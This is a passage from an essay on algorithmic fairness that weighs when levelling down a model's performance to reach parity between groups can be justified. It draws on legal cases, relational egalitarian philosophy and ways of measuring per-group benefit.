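Unequal treatment can insult people as well as deprive them of something. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a case about spousal benefits, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a court could remedy the stigma of unequal treatment by withdrawing the benefits from the favoured group.

Withdrawing a benefit from everyone can also insult one group. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This insulted black residents because it showed that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. Benton County, Oregon, had the opposite motive when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The legal scholar Deborah Brake regards this as a protest on behalf of the people the law excluded.

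These cases suggest that the message depends on who withdraws the benefit, why they do it, and whether people notice. A company that quietly lowers a model's accuracy for men expresses very little to anyone. This defence is much more plausible when a company publicly withdraws a product until it works for everybody.

A constraint that lowers the income of a model's owner may also push the owner to collect better data. Suppose the owner's income depends on average benefit, and better data on C would allow a model with a benefit of 0.75 for every group. Without a constraint, the owner uses Model 1, which already averages 0.75, so better data would not increase income. Under strict parity, the owner has to use Model 4, which averages 0.50, and better data would raise the average to 0.75. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that this pressure can be strong when the advantaged group is the largest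 group of customers.

This argument depends on whether the owner can get the data. If the data never arrive, all three groups end up with a worse model than they could have had. The argument also supports other rules at least as well. A floor of 0.70 for every group would rule out all four models and give the owner the same reason to improve them. A large enough fine would also give the owner that reason, and the burden would fall on the owner rather than on the people who rely on the predictions.

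### Standing to one another as equals

Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, hold that the point of equality is for people to relate to one another as equals, without a hierarchy that treats some as inferior. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most research on fair models instead treats equality as distributing something equally, usually opportunity. Distributive equality helps with harms such as lost income. According to Kong, it cannot explain why it is wrong for a model to reinforce stereotypes or erase a group from view, so fairness needs both kinds of equality.

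Suppose a program that labels photographs is wrong about 2 per cent of the people in each of two groups. Its mistakes about one group are trivial, such as naming the wrong kind of hat, while its mistakes about the other are demeaning. The error rates are equal, and so is every measure computed from them. A defender of distributive metrics could reply that demeaning errors should carry a larger loss. The metrics would then reflect the inequality, but someone would first have to judge which errors are demeaning, and the size of the loss would not explain what is wrong with them. Kong's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what explains the wrong than as a claim that such harms can never be represented numerically.

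Relational equality also explains what was wrong in Jackson. After the city closed its pools, both races had access to the same number of them, so a parity metric would show no inequality. But the city had reinforced the hierarchy that desegregation was supposed to end.

In other cases, relational equality can support levelling down. Suppose automatic gates at a border recognise nearly all light-skinned travellers but often fail to recognise dark-skinned ones, whom officers then question in view of the queue. If the border agency turns the gates off, officers must check everyone, and all travellers are worse off in waiting time. But the agency has stopped publicly sorting people by skin colour, and many dark-skinned travellers might prefer the longer wait. This is probably the strongest kind of case for levelling down, and it works because the people who were worse off gain something that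 waiting time does not measure.

### Measuring whether a loss was justified

Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups' rates, which hides who gained and who lost. Delaney and colleagues recommend focusing on the model's performance for each group, because this shows direct harms such as poor accuracy or a low selection rate. Designers should report these figures from before and after changing the model, using data from people who were not in the training set.

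They also need to compare the model with the best alternative. They can do this by requiring every group's rate to be at least as high as the worst-off group's rate under the equal model, and then finding the model that is best for everyone else. Under Model 4, that minimum is 0.50. Model 2 meets it while giving A 0.35 more and B 0.25 more than Model 4 does, so the losses to A and B under Model 4 do not benefit C.

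In the bank example, a floor of 40 per cent would give women as many loans as parity did and let all 50 men keep theirs, with one fewer correct decision instead of two. Reaching parity at 50 per cent would be harder to defend as a benefit to women, since six or seven of the next ten women to get loans would probably default.

Wilms and Heitz's method could help with this search. In an example with two groups, they tried 1,000 thresholds per group and selected people either above or below each one, which gave four million combinations. A designer could do the same and record each group's benefit for every combination.

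Some apparent losses are due to chance. Tomar examined cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex. In 69.9 per cent of them, the method had also widened the gap between groups defined by both race and sex, or lowered accuracy for the worst-served of these groups. But the figure was 55.0 per cent when Tomar compared runs of the ordinary model that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sampled data. Designers should therefore rerun both the ordinary and the constrained model several times before concluding that a constraint harmed anyone.

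The defences of levelling down need evidence. If a good is positional, the worse-off group's outcomes, such as the number of its members who find jobs, should improve when the better-off group gets less of the good. An owner who accepts a worse model to spur improvement should say what data it will collect and set a date by which accuracy for the worst-served group should rise. Claims about respect are harder to test, but a designer can ask the people a model serves worst whether they would prefer an equal model to an unequal one that serves them better.
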